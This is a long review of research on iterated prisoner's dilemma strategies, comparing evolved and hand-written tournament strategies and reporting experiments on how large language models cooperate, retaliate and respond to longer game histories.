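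Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used algorithms to design strategies that beat the ones people had written. They trained the strategies against a public library of more than 170 programs, mostly with an evolutionary algorithm. In each of 500 generations, 40 candidates played against the library, the ten best survived, and altered copies filled the other places. For one type of strategy, a lookup table of probabilities, the researchers instead used a particle swarm, a group of candidates that move through the possible settings towards the best ones found so far. Both methods score a strategy by its average payoff over whole matches, whereas a Q-learner updates after every round.

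### What each type remembers

| Type | What determines the next move |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | The co-player's first two moves and both players' last two moves |
| Probabilistic lookup table | The same six moves, but with a probability of cooperating for each case |
| Finite-state machine | Its current state and the co-player's last move |
| Hidden Markov model | Its current state, which changes at random with probabilities that depend on the last round |
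| Neural network | The same six moves, the round number, and each player's total cooperations and defections |

The lookup table has 64 entries, one for each possible sequence of the six moves, and it uses their order. A finite-state machine has no fixed memory window. Through training, its states can come to represent a count, a particular sequence or something that happened long ago. The machine doesn't take its own last move as input, so it responds only to the co-player, as a reactive strategy does, and can't detect its own execution errors.

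Only the neural network receives running totals. It also sees the latest moves in order, so it isn't a counting strategy.

### Order, totals and errors

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with Axelrod's payoffs and matches of 200 rounds. Full cooperation earns 3 a round. They repeated the exercise with a 5 per cent chance that any move would be reversed. These are the average scores per round, with ranks in brackets:

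| Strategy | No errors | 5 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2.955 (1st) | Below 15th |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 (2nd) | 2.392 (6th) |
| Finite-state machine, 16 states | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| Neural network | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Finite-state machine, trained with errors | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Neural network, trained with errors | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
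| Probabilistic lookup table, trained with errors | Below 15th | 2.371 (11th) |
| DBS, written by hand for games with errors | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |

Trained strategies took the first 11 places when there were no errors, and tit-for-tat (TFT) never won. The type of memory made little difference, since the top three scores were almost equal.

The type of strategy mattered more when there were errors. Among the strategies trained for errors, the neural network and the finite-state machine did much better than the lookup table. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds are too few to tell accidents from probing, apology and retaliation. Running totals can't be the main reason for the difference, because the finite-state machine did almost as well as the network without any. Both can carry information from more than two rounds ago. But nobody retrained the network without its totals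 or without the order of the latest moves, so the tournament doesn't show how much either contributed.

Remembering opening moves seems to help too. A probabilistic strategy that remembered the last round and the co-player's first move scored 2.912, compared with 2.901 for one that remembered only the last round. The difference is small, but Harper and colleagues found the same pattern among lookup tables generally. In a tournament, a player has to work out which of many opponents it is facing, and the first moves are a clue. Against a known opponent with a short memory, a player gains nothing by remembering them.

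The library also contains some true counting strategies, all written by hand. One, Soft Go By Majority, cooperates if the co-player has cooperated at least as often as it has defected. It finished around 100th in a tournament of about 220 programs described in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (Vincent and Fryer, 2021), slightly ahead of tit-for-two-tats and two-tits-for-tat. But win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) ranked similarly, so counting alone doesn't explain the low ranks. A fair comparison would need counting strategies trained the same way as the top-ranked strategies.

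### Are the winners nice, and are they partners?

According to Harper and colleagues, the best strategies never defected first. They cooperated fully with each other and retaliated quickly against weaker programs that defected. The researchers suggest that the strategies learned not to defect first by training against harsh opponents in the library, some of which never cooperate again after a second defection.

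A nice strategy can still defect after a round of mutual cooperation if someone defected earlier in the match. In one tournament reported in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), the lookup table always opened with cooperation but cooperated after only 84 per cent of the rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table keeps the co-player's first two moves in memory, so it can treat a player who defected in either of them differently for the rest of the match.

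Whether a nice strategy is also a partner depends on its best possible opponent, and training against a fixed library doesn't test that. Full response probabilities are available for the simplest trained strategies, which remember one round. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, compared the results of training for three different goals:

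| Goal of training | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the player defected | Both defected | Partner? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 | Yes | No |
| Taking over a population | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Largest lead over the opponent | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

The last two columns are calculated from the probabilities, assuming no errors. Training for population takeover typically produced GRIM. Training for a lead produced a strategy close to GRIM that sometimes defects first. When two copies of this strategy play each other, they stop cooperating for good after about ten rounds on average.

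The payoff-trained strategy is a partner because it is slow to resume cooperation. It stops cooperating only after the co-player defects against it, and then with probability 0.48. It resumes only after mutual defection, and then with probability 0.12. In a long match it must stop about as often as it resumes, so there are about four rounds of mutual defection for each round in which the co-player exploits it. Compared with full cooperation, the co-player gains 2 in the exploited round and loses 2 in each of the other four. Slow resumption also lets the strategy forgive 52 per cent of defections while it is cooperating, whereas a reactive-1 partner can forgive at most a third at these payoffs. The strategy isn't a rival, because a player who always defects (ALLD) averages 1.8 against it, while it averages only 0.8.

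Two copies of the strategy recover poorly from errors. If one defects by accident, it keeps defecting for as long as the other cooperates. Once both are defecting, they return to mutual cooperation only if both resume in the same round, which has a probability of about 1.5 per cent. On average, they lose about 100 rounds of mutual cooperation after a single accident. A strategy that plays more than 170 other programs and at most one copy of itself loses almost nothing from this weakness, so there was little pressure in training to remove it. However, a population of such players would cooperate badly.

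Nobody has reported a comparable test of the winning strategies with longer memories. The calculation would be manageable for the lookup table, because a best reply needs to distinguish only 64 cases.

Su and colleagues proved that their Q-learned strategy, MTBR, is a partner over a wide range of payoffs. After the opening rounds, MTBR differs from TFT only in cooperating after two rounds of mutual defection. A co-player must defect at least three times for each of these cooperations, so in the donation game it can't profit if b/3 is at most b − c, or b is at least 1.5c. MTBR must also open with cooperation to count as nice, but its first move is random in the researchers' examples.

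### Learning to recognise a copy

A strategy that has to take over a population often plays copies of itself. Knight and colleagues simulated such takeovers with a Moran process. In each round, every member plays every other, one member is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random member. This repeats until only one strategy is left. The researchers trained three finite-state machines to take over populations in which half the members started with the trained strategy and the other half with one of 150 opposing strategies.

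Two of the machines evolved a handshake, an opening sequence by which copies recognise each other, without anyone programming it. TF1 opens with CCD and cooperates afterwards only if the co-player has done the same. TF2 opens with CD, and two copies of it both play CDD before settling into cooperation. In TF1's training population of 12, each copy initially had five other copies among its 11 co-players, so a defection that identified them could make up for the points it lost. In an ordinary tournament, the same defection would mostly provoke retaliation.

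Neither machine is a partner. Both defect first, and when a co-player that always cooperates fails the handshake, they exploit it. The co-player would do better to give the right signal and then cooperate.

The handshakes also depend on the order of moves. CCD and DCC contain the same number of cooperations, but only CCD identifies a copy of TF1. A player that only counted cooperations would have to accept both. This is the clearest use of order in any of the trained strategies, and it restricts cooperation to copies and a few programs with similar openings.

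Handshakes protected an established population better than they helped a newcomer. In populations of 14 players, TF1 eliminated a lone outsider in 99.7 per cent of cases, averaged over opponents, compared with 93 per cent by chance. But as a lone invader, TF1 ranked only 46th of 164 strategies. The best invader was the 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained for payoff, which took over in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent by chance. It is nice to other strategies, so it earns well when surrounded by them.

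The third machine, TF3, has no handshake. It cooperates with any opponent until the opponent has defected a few times, then defects for the rest of the match. Knight and colleagues trained it with a 1 per cent error rate, which may have made a handshake too unreliable, but they also gave it fewer states and used a smaller population in training. Three machines are too few to separate these possible causes. The researchers didn't test the handshakes with errors, but thought they might be brittle.

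### What tournament winners have in common

A high rank in one tournament may depend on which other strategies entered. To reduce this problem, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. They varied the number of rounds and the error rate, and in some tournaments matches could end at random after any round.

Ten of the 15 best strategies in the standard tournaments came from the 2017 study. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, although those trained with errors tended to adapt best to other conditions. Winners were usually nice when matches were long or had no errors. They also tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant, except when matches had both errors and random endings. TFT does this by copying its opponents, which may help explain its early success.

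Forgiveness is harder to interpret. Across all strategies, those that cooperated more often after an unreturned cooperation tended to rank lower. But many winners cooperated about half the time in that situation, and in tournaments without errors, a second group of winners almost never did. Some forgiveness is evidently compatible with winning, but many programs in the library forgive too much.

Memory length correlated only weakly with rank (about 0.1), with longer memories doing slightly better. In the standard tournaments, the correlation was 0.41 for how readily a strategy cooperated after mutual defection, with more cooperation meaning a worse rank. Glynatsi and colleagues measured memory as the share of the match a strategy uses, which doesn't distinguish a running total from a complete ordered record. They also recorded responses only to the previous round, so their data can't be used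 to tell whether winners used the order of earlier moves.

### Newer entrants and older ones

Vincent and Fryer soon beat the 2017 winners. They wrote a ten-state machine by hand, based on how often the top 80 strategies cooperated after each outcome, and then evolved it. The final version had only six states and scored 2.844 in the full tournament, ahead of the lookup table's 2.828. It has one rule per state for each of the co-player's two possible moves, or 12 rules in total, compared with the lookup table's 64 entries.

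In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the tournament's original code running again. TFT won 63 per cent of 25,000 repetitions. When they added one to four newer programs to the 63 originals, in every possible combination, TFT still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the tournaments. The original field suited TFT because most programs cooperated readily and many of the people who wrote them already knew how well TFT had done.

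TFT lost that advantage when all 272 programs played together. The 2017 lookup table came first with a score of 2.802, and trained strategies took 11 of the top 16 places. They cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker programs.

Several of the hand-written programs near the top respond to the co-player's latest move and also keep a running total of its past moves. The original version of Gradual, which came ninth, answers a new defection with a series of defections that gets longer as the co-player's total number of defections rises, then cooperates twice to restore cooperation. The best of Axelrod's original entrants, a program by Otto Borufsen, came 16th. It mostly plays TFT, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the co-player has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the co-player seems random or hostile. It had finished third in the original field, and it overtook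 TFT there too when the error rate was 1 per cent.

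## How large language models play the game

Unlike the learners in earlier sections, most large language models have never trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their moves therefore reflect dispositions they already had, rather than what they would learn from the game's payoffs.

Such a disposition can still be a partner strategy if the model never defects first, punishes defection enough to make it unprofitable, and leaves co-players no other profitable way to deviate. Most experiments test only one or two of these requirements.

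### Asking for one move at a time

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the prisoner's dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt didn't name the game, and it called the moves L and R so that the models couldn't rely on the words "cooperate" and "defect".

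The models didn't play whole games in the main experiment. The researchers asked each model for its opening move and for its next move after each possible outcome of the previous round. They repeated every question 50 times and used the share of cooperative answers as the model's probability of cooperating. This gives a complete memory-1 strategy, including responses to situations that two cooperative models would never reach in play. The models cooperated this many times out of 50:

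| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o played GRIM. Claude played a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only when the co-player alone defected in the last round. Llama's answers resembled generous tit-for-tat (GTFT).

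None of the five strategies is reactive, because each model's response to its co-player's last move also depended on its own last move. GPT-4o returned cooperation only if it had also just cooperated. Claude never cooperated after the co-player alone had defected but always did after both had. Even Llama, which came closest to a reactive strategy, cooperated 26 per cent of the time after the co-player alone had defected and 56 per cent of the time after both had.

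Fifty answers leave some doubt about whether a model is nice. When a model cooperated all 50 times, the researchers' confidence interval for its cooperation rate ran from 93 to 100 per cent, so it might still defect occasionally. If two GRIM players each had a 1 per cent chance of defecting after a round of mutual cooperation, they would stop cooperating for good after about 50 rounds on average. The researchers also chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers are weak evidence of how a model would respond to different wording.

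### Partners with nothing to spare

Pal and colleagues looked for profitable deviations by comparing each estimated strategy with all 32 deterministic memory-1 strategies. Levínský and colleagues had shown that one of these is always a best reply, so no others need checking. In the infinitely repeated game, all five estimated strategies qualified as partners, and GPT-4o's was also a rival.

The researchers required a partner to be a Nash equilibrium and to cooperate fully with a copy of itself in the long run, so their definition allows an occasional defection at the start. Gemini opened with defection in 9 of 50 trials, so it isn't nice and isn't a partner by this report's definition. The researchers' test also applies only to the estimated strategies, and a model given the whole game might respond to more than the last round.

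Claude's and GPT-5's strategies only just qualify as partners. Against a player who always defects (ALLD), both alternate between cooperating and defecting. The defector receives 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as under full cooperation. If the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, earlier rounds count slightly more. Because the defector receives the 5 first, its average rises to about 3.01, and neither strategy is an equilibrium. Gemini's strategy isn't one either, because some other strategies score higher against its opening defections than a copy of it would. Only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remain partners.

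Pal and colleagues also varied the cost of cooperating, c, using the payoffs of a donation game with b = 10 and adding a constant to each. At c = 5, which gives the same cost-to-benefit ratio as b = 1 and c = 0.5, all five strategies were partners by the researchers' definition. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, stayed the same at every cost from 0 to 9, although it is a partner only if the cost is at most half the benefit. At c = 6, a third of randomly chosen memory-1 strategies earned more against Claude than Claude earned against a copy of itself, and this share rose to 89 per cent at c = 9.

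GPT-5 changed its play in the direction that theory recommends, cooperating after mutual defection in 49 of 50 trials at c = 1 but in only 24 at c = 9. Llama's responses followed no clear pattern. After the co-player alone had defected, it cooperated 43 times at c = 1, 13 times at c = 2 and 30 times at c = 3. At c = 3, it cooperated too often after these defections to be a partner.

Changing the expected length of the game had similarly mixed effects. As the chance of stopping rose from 1 to 50 per cent, GPT-5's rate of cooperation after exploiting its co-player fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Gemini opened with cooperation less often, although the paper's tables give different numbers for this. Claude didn't change. Llama switched to GRIM, or something very close to it, whenever the prompt mentioned a chance of stopping. GRIM is a partner even when that chance is 50 per cent, but Llama played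 the same way when it was 1 per cent, so it hadn't adapted to short games.

### One sentence can change the strategy

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt. When told to maximise their own payoffs, which economic theory assumes players already do, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o opened with defection every time and defected in nearly all other situations. Llama played GRIM, and GPT-5 still opened with cooperation. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models played ALLD or something close to it.

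Friendly instructions could also turn a partner into a non-partner. When told to "be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally (ALLC), which lets any defector exploit it. When told to think about fair outcomes, GPT-5 played Forgiver but failed to punish one exploitation in 50, which was enough to give constant defection a slightly higher payoff than cooperation.

Most of the models cooperated only when they expected further rounds. In a single-round game, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials, while Gemini cooperated eight times and Llama every time. *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, also reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, which never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single-round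 game.

### Ten rounds against each other

Pal and colleagues also had each pair of models play two ten-round games, with the full history in the prompt. In one, the prompt gave ten rounds as the minimum, and every model cooperated throughout. In the other, the prompt gave the length as exactly ten rounds, and only GPT-5 defected, in the last round of each of its games. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round even though it offers the same incentives as the single-round game, in which they always defected.

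These games tested only whether the models would defect first. Nobody defected before the last round, so the models had no opportunity to punish anyone.

The researchers then calculated how the estimated memory-1 strategies would do against each other in 15 tournaments, one for each set of payoffs, stopping probability or neutral wording. Claude's strategy won 12 of them when the strategies also played copies of themselves, and 11 when they didn't.

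In the tournament based on the original prompt, GPT-5's strategy came first with 14.9793 points, narrowly ahead of Claude's with 14.9792. Full cooperation in all five matches would have earned 15. Any two strategies that both opened with cooperation earned 3 points each, so the ranking depended on how they dealt with Gemini's opening defections. Forgiver handles such openings well because it returns to cooperation after mutual defection. For the same reason, it would do worse than GRIM against ALLD, averaging 0.5 a round to GRIM's nearly 1, but no such player took part in that tournament.

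### Twenty-five models and opposite trends

Cooperation rates differ more across a wider range of models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were given this number and the full history of play. Across ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

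The two models at the extremes faced different opponents. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both each other and fixed strategies. Nine of the most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A reciprocating player's cooperation rate depends heavily on how cooperative its opponents are, so some of the gap between the two models may come from the difference in opponents.

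The trends among smaller models are easier to interpret, because these models all belonged to the group of 16:

| Model family | Cooperation rate, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3%; GPT-4.1: 38.5%; GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1%; GPT-5: 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5: 28.5%; Gemini 3: 56.8% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's became much more cooperative. The decline may not extend to OpenAI's larger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time against the fixed strategies.

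Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its co-player's last move:

| Model | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models punish defection more often than a partner must. With Axelrod's payoffs, a reactive-1 partner can forgive up to a third of defections, but these models forgave fewer than one in 20.

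It is less clear whether the models are nice, because the averages don't show when a model defected after cooperation. If Claude Opus 4.6 defected at random 7 per cent of the time after cooperation, two copies would eventually cooperate in only about 38 per cent of rounds, since each defection would usually provoke another. If most of these defections came late in the game or were responses to earlier ones, the model could be much closer to a partner. Affonso didn't train or search for opponents that could exploit the models, so the experiment doesn't test the third requirement.

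Llama 3.3 70B responded differently in the two studies. In Affonso's games it cooperated more often after a defection than after a cooperation, whereas in Pal and colleagues' main experiment it almost always returned cooperation. Affonso allowed more randomness in the model's answers, stated the number of rounds and combined results from several games. The difference in behavior is another reason not to treat a model's strategy as fixed.

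### The last round

In the last round of Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Ordinary reciprocity could explain why their cooperation fell from nearly 100 per cent in the first round. With the response rates in the table, and no special rule for the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if its opponents had cooperated 59 per cent of the time in round 9.

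More recent evidence also points to differences between developers' models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous co-players to the end, GPT-5.2 reliably defected, and Gemini 3's behaviour depended on the circumstances. The researchers point out that someone who knew which model they faced could time a defection accordingly. All of these models predate the second half of 2026, and their results may not carry over to newer ones, given such large changes between generations.

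### Earlier experiments and comparisons with people

Early studies found large differences in how models respond to defection. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 opened with cooperation but never cooperated again after a single defection. It did the same when the researchers renamed the moves or replaced points with dollars, but it would resume cooperating when they told it that the other player could make mistakes. GPT-4 was therefore nice and punished severely in these games, but ten rounds against a few opponents can't rule out every profitable deviation.

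In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) paired three older models for 100 rounds with opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often failed to retaliate even when the opponent cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 behaved more like GRIM. Random opponents don't respond to a model's moves, so the models gained nothing by cooperating. The experiment measured niceness and forgiveness, but not whether an adaptive opponent could have exploited the models.

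Researchers at King's College London and the University of Oxford put models from three developers into evolutionary tournaments with classical strategies. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports more than 30,000 decisions in seven tournaments, mostly by small or older models. According to Pal and colleagues, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative, and Claude was forgiving. Affonso later found almost the reverse for small OpenAI and Google models. The tournaments tested retaliation against a varied field, but an opponent outside that field might still profit by defecting against a model that survived.

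Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and concluded that the models did as well as the best of those strategies. They describe the models as nice and quick to retaliate, but don't name them. They also count wins over individual opponents, which measures rivalry more than partnership. Tit-for-tat (TFT), for example, never outscores its co-player in a match.

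The comparison between models and people is unreliable. It involved ten participants, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people or models adapted faster when an opponent changed strategy. One table gives the model a cooperation rate of 81.4 per cent and an average payoff of 4.25 against fixed strategies. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds.

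*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with data from an earlier experiment on people. The people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most of the models didn't show a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

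Gao and Raffo measured only cooperation rates, which aren't enough to identify a partner. When both players cooperate in all 100 rounds, ALLC, TFT and GRIM produce the same record. Qwen's perfect score is consistent with niceness, but it doesn't show whether the model would have punished a defection.

### When the true rule is not on the list

Researchers who have only a record of an agent's play usually infer its strategy by comparing the record with known strategies. Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on games played by TFT, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), ALLC and ALLD, with occasional errors. They used the classifiers to label language models' play in ten-round games and analysed only predictions with a probability above 0.9.

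A strategy that isn't on the list can still be confidently mislabeled as one that is. Suppose a model plays Forgiver and its co-player defects only in round 4. The model defects in round 5 and cooperates in every other round, exactly as TFT would. ALLC would have cooperated in round 5, and WSLS would have defected again in round 6, so each fits all but one move.

With an assumed error rate of 5 per cent, this record is 19 times as likely under TFT as under either ALLC or WSLS, and ALLD is practically ruled out. If all four strategies were equally likely beforehand, the probability of TFT is 19/21, or about 90.5 per cent, which is high enough for the wrong label to pass the filter.

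The error matters because Forgiver is much easier to exploit. With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD averages 1 point per round against TFT in the long run but 3 against Forgiver. Telling them apart requires the co-player to defect twice in a row, after which TFT defects again but Forgiver returns to cooperation.

Longer records solve this problem only if the true strategy is among the candidates. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), a statistical method picked the likeliest candidate for each simulated player. It was always correct when given 100 or more rounds, but the candidates always included the player's true strategy.

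Asking a model directly for its responses avoids the list, but the label given to the resulting strategy can still mislead. Pal and colleagues estimated that Gemini cooperated after 42 per cent of mutual defections, both with the original prompt and with one that mentioned a 1 per cent chance of stopping. They called the first strategy close to WSLS, which recovers from mistakes, and the second close to GRIM, which doesn't.

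## What language models do with a longer history

Longer memory raised cooperation in the imitating populations that Glynatsi and colleagues simulated. Researchers give a language model a longer memory by putting more past rounds into its prompt. This doesn't change the model itself, which could ignore the extra rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many models instead cooperate less with a longer history.

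### From zero to eighty visible rounds

Seven open models played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games for up to 500 rounds. Each prompt listed the moves and payoffs of the most recent 0 to 80 rounds in order. It also included the probability of another round, which was 99 per cent. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 200 and c = 100, plus 100, so the ratio c/b was 0.5. The models cooperated in these percentages of rounds, averaged over three runs:

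| Visible rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 81.7 | 2.7 to 54.4 |
| 1 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 93.6 | 99.9 to 100 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 94.3 | 100 |
| 40 | 12.3 | 91.3 | 100 |
| 80 | 20.6 | 85.3 | 100 |

GPT-OSS-20B's biggest drop came between three and five visible rounds, so the length of the text is very unlikely to have caused it. The other five models almost never defected once they could see at least one round. Their longer records therefore contained almost only mutual cooperation, so these games don't show how those models would respond to a long record that included defections.

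Liu and colleagues first list Mistral-7B among the models that cooperated consistently in the prisoner's dilemma, but later say that longer history harmed its cooperation in all four games. The figures in their appendix narrowly support the second claim. A model counted as unaffected only if it cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time, and Mistral-7B fell below that at five visible rounds and again from 20 onwards. With 80 visible rounds, it still cooperated 85 per cent of the time.

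The researchers found that longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of seven models and four games. The declines varied widely in size. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent in the Trust Game, a two-player dilemma with unequal payoffs, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined in only two of the seven models.

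A longer history has also made one model more cooperative. In 100-round games reported in *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 kept defecting when given only the last ten rounds, but returned to full cooperation after about round 50 when given the full history. The amount of history did not change how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved.

### How a defection stays in the record

Liu and colleagues propose that the decline starts with an occasional defection, which provokes retaliation. Both moves then stay in the prompt until they drop out of the history window. As defections accumulate, the model increasingly continues the pattern instead of acting to restore cooperation. In one public goods game with 80 past rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning in round 500 was a copy of the record for round 499.

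In theory, there is no reason for a longer memory to make a player less forgiving. With no discounting and c/b = 0.5, a counting partner that remembers 80 rounds can still cooperate 99.4 per cent of the time after a single defection, compared with 75 per cent if it remembers only two. But a player that defects whenever its record contains a defection punishes for longer the more rounds it remembers. This player only needs to count defections, so a decline like GPT-OSS-20B's is not evidence that a model uses the order of moves.

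To test their explanation, the researchers searched more than 378,000 pieces of written reasoning for two sets of keywords, one forward-looking, with terms such as "future" and "reputation", and the other about risk and past behaviour. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of keyword matches where cooperation had lasted and 34 per cent where it had declined. This is weak evidence, because the second set includes "pattern" and "consistently", which a model might also use to describe steady cooperation. A model may also write less about the future because it has already stopped cooperating.

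Pairs with unequal memories provide better evidence. When one player in the Trust Game saw two rounds of history and its copy saw 80, the player that saw two cooperated more often in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both played the same match, so the difference came from how much of it each could see, or possibly from their unequal roles in the game.

### Replacing the history

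Next, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but changed what it contained. In the Trust Game, they replaced the oldest rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation and left only the most recent ones real. The table compares cooperation rates, in per cent, with those of models that saw only two real rounds and nothing else:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
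|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

The length of the prompt therefore can't explain the decline. All five models also cooperated more with the invented history than with a short real one, so a long record of cooperation made them more cooperative.

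The experiment doesn't show whether the models used the order of moves or only the totals, because replacing defections with cooperation changes both. When 40 of the 80 rounds were invented, at least half of the recorded moves were cooperative, yet three of the five models cooperated only 10 to 14 per cent of the time. They may have given more weight to the recent, real rounds. But a player that ignores order and cooperates only when most of the recorded moves are cooperative would behave the same way. Shuffling the real rounds would have changed the order without changing the totals, but Liu and colleagues didn't try this.

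They came closest in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5 and whoever claims less gets a bonus taken from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In one version, they drew the invented rounds from the actual mix of claims, then changed every 2 or 3 to a 2 and every 4 or 5 to a 5. This roughly preserved the balance between low and high claims but not their order.

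With 78 such rounds and two real ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as with its real history (2.7 per cent). With an invented history of pure cooperation, it cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time. These results would be expected if only the mix of moves affected the model's choices. Gemma-3-12B, however, cooperated 94.5 per cent of the time with the redrawn history and 35.3 per cent with the real one. The loss of order could explain that difference, but so could the changed claims, since every 4 had become a fully cooperative 5.

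### Training and reasoning

If models cooperate less because their reasoning stops being forward-looking, training them on forward-looking reasoning should help. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma.

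The researchers selected the examples by their reasoning, not their final move, but 98 per cent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation. The model may simply have learned to cooperate, or even to prefer the label A0, which the prompts use for the cooperative move in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the Trust Game. The Traveler's Dilemma is a better test because its cooperative move is A3. The trained model usually chose A3, although in some runs both players ended up making low claims.

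The trained model played only copies of itself, so its perfect score in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show how it would respond to a player that always defects (ALLD).

The researchers also ran all the games without asking for written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, this slowed the decline in GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation but didn't prevent it. With ten visible rounds, the model cooperated 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent when it reasoned. With 80 visible rounds and no written reasoning, it cooperated 25.3 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B cooperated fully at every history length except three rounds.

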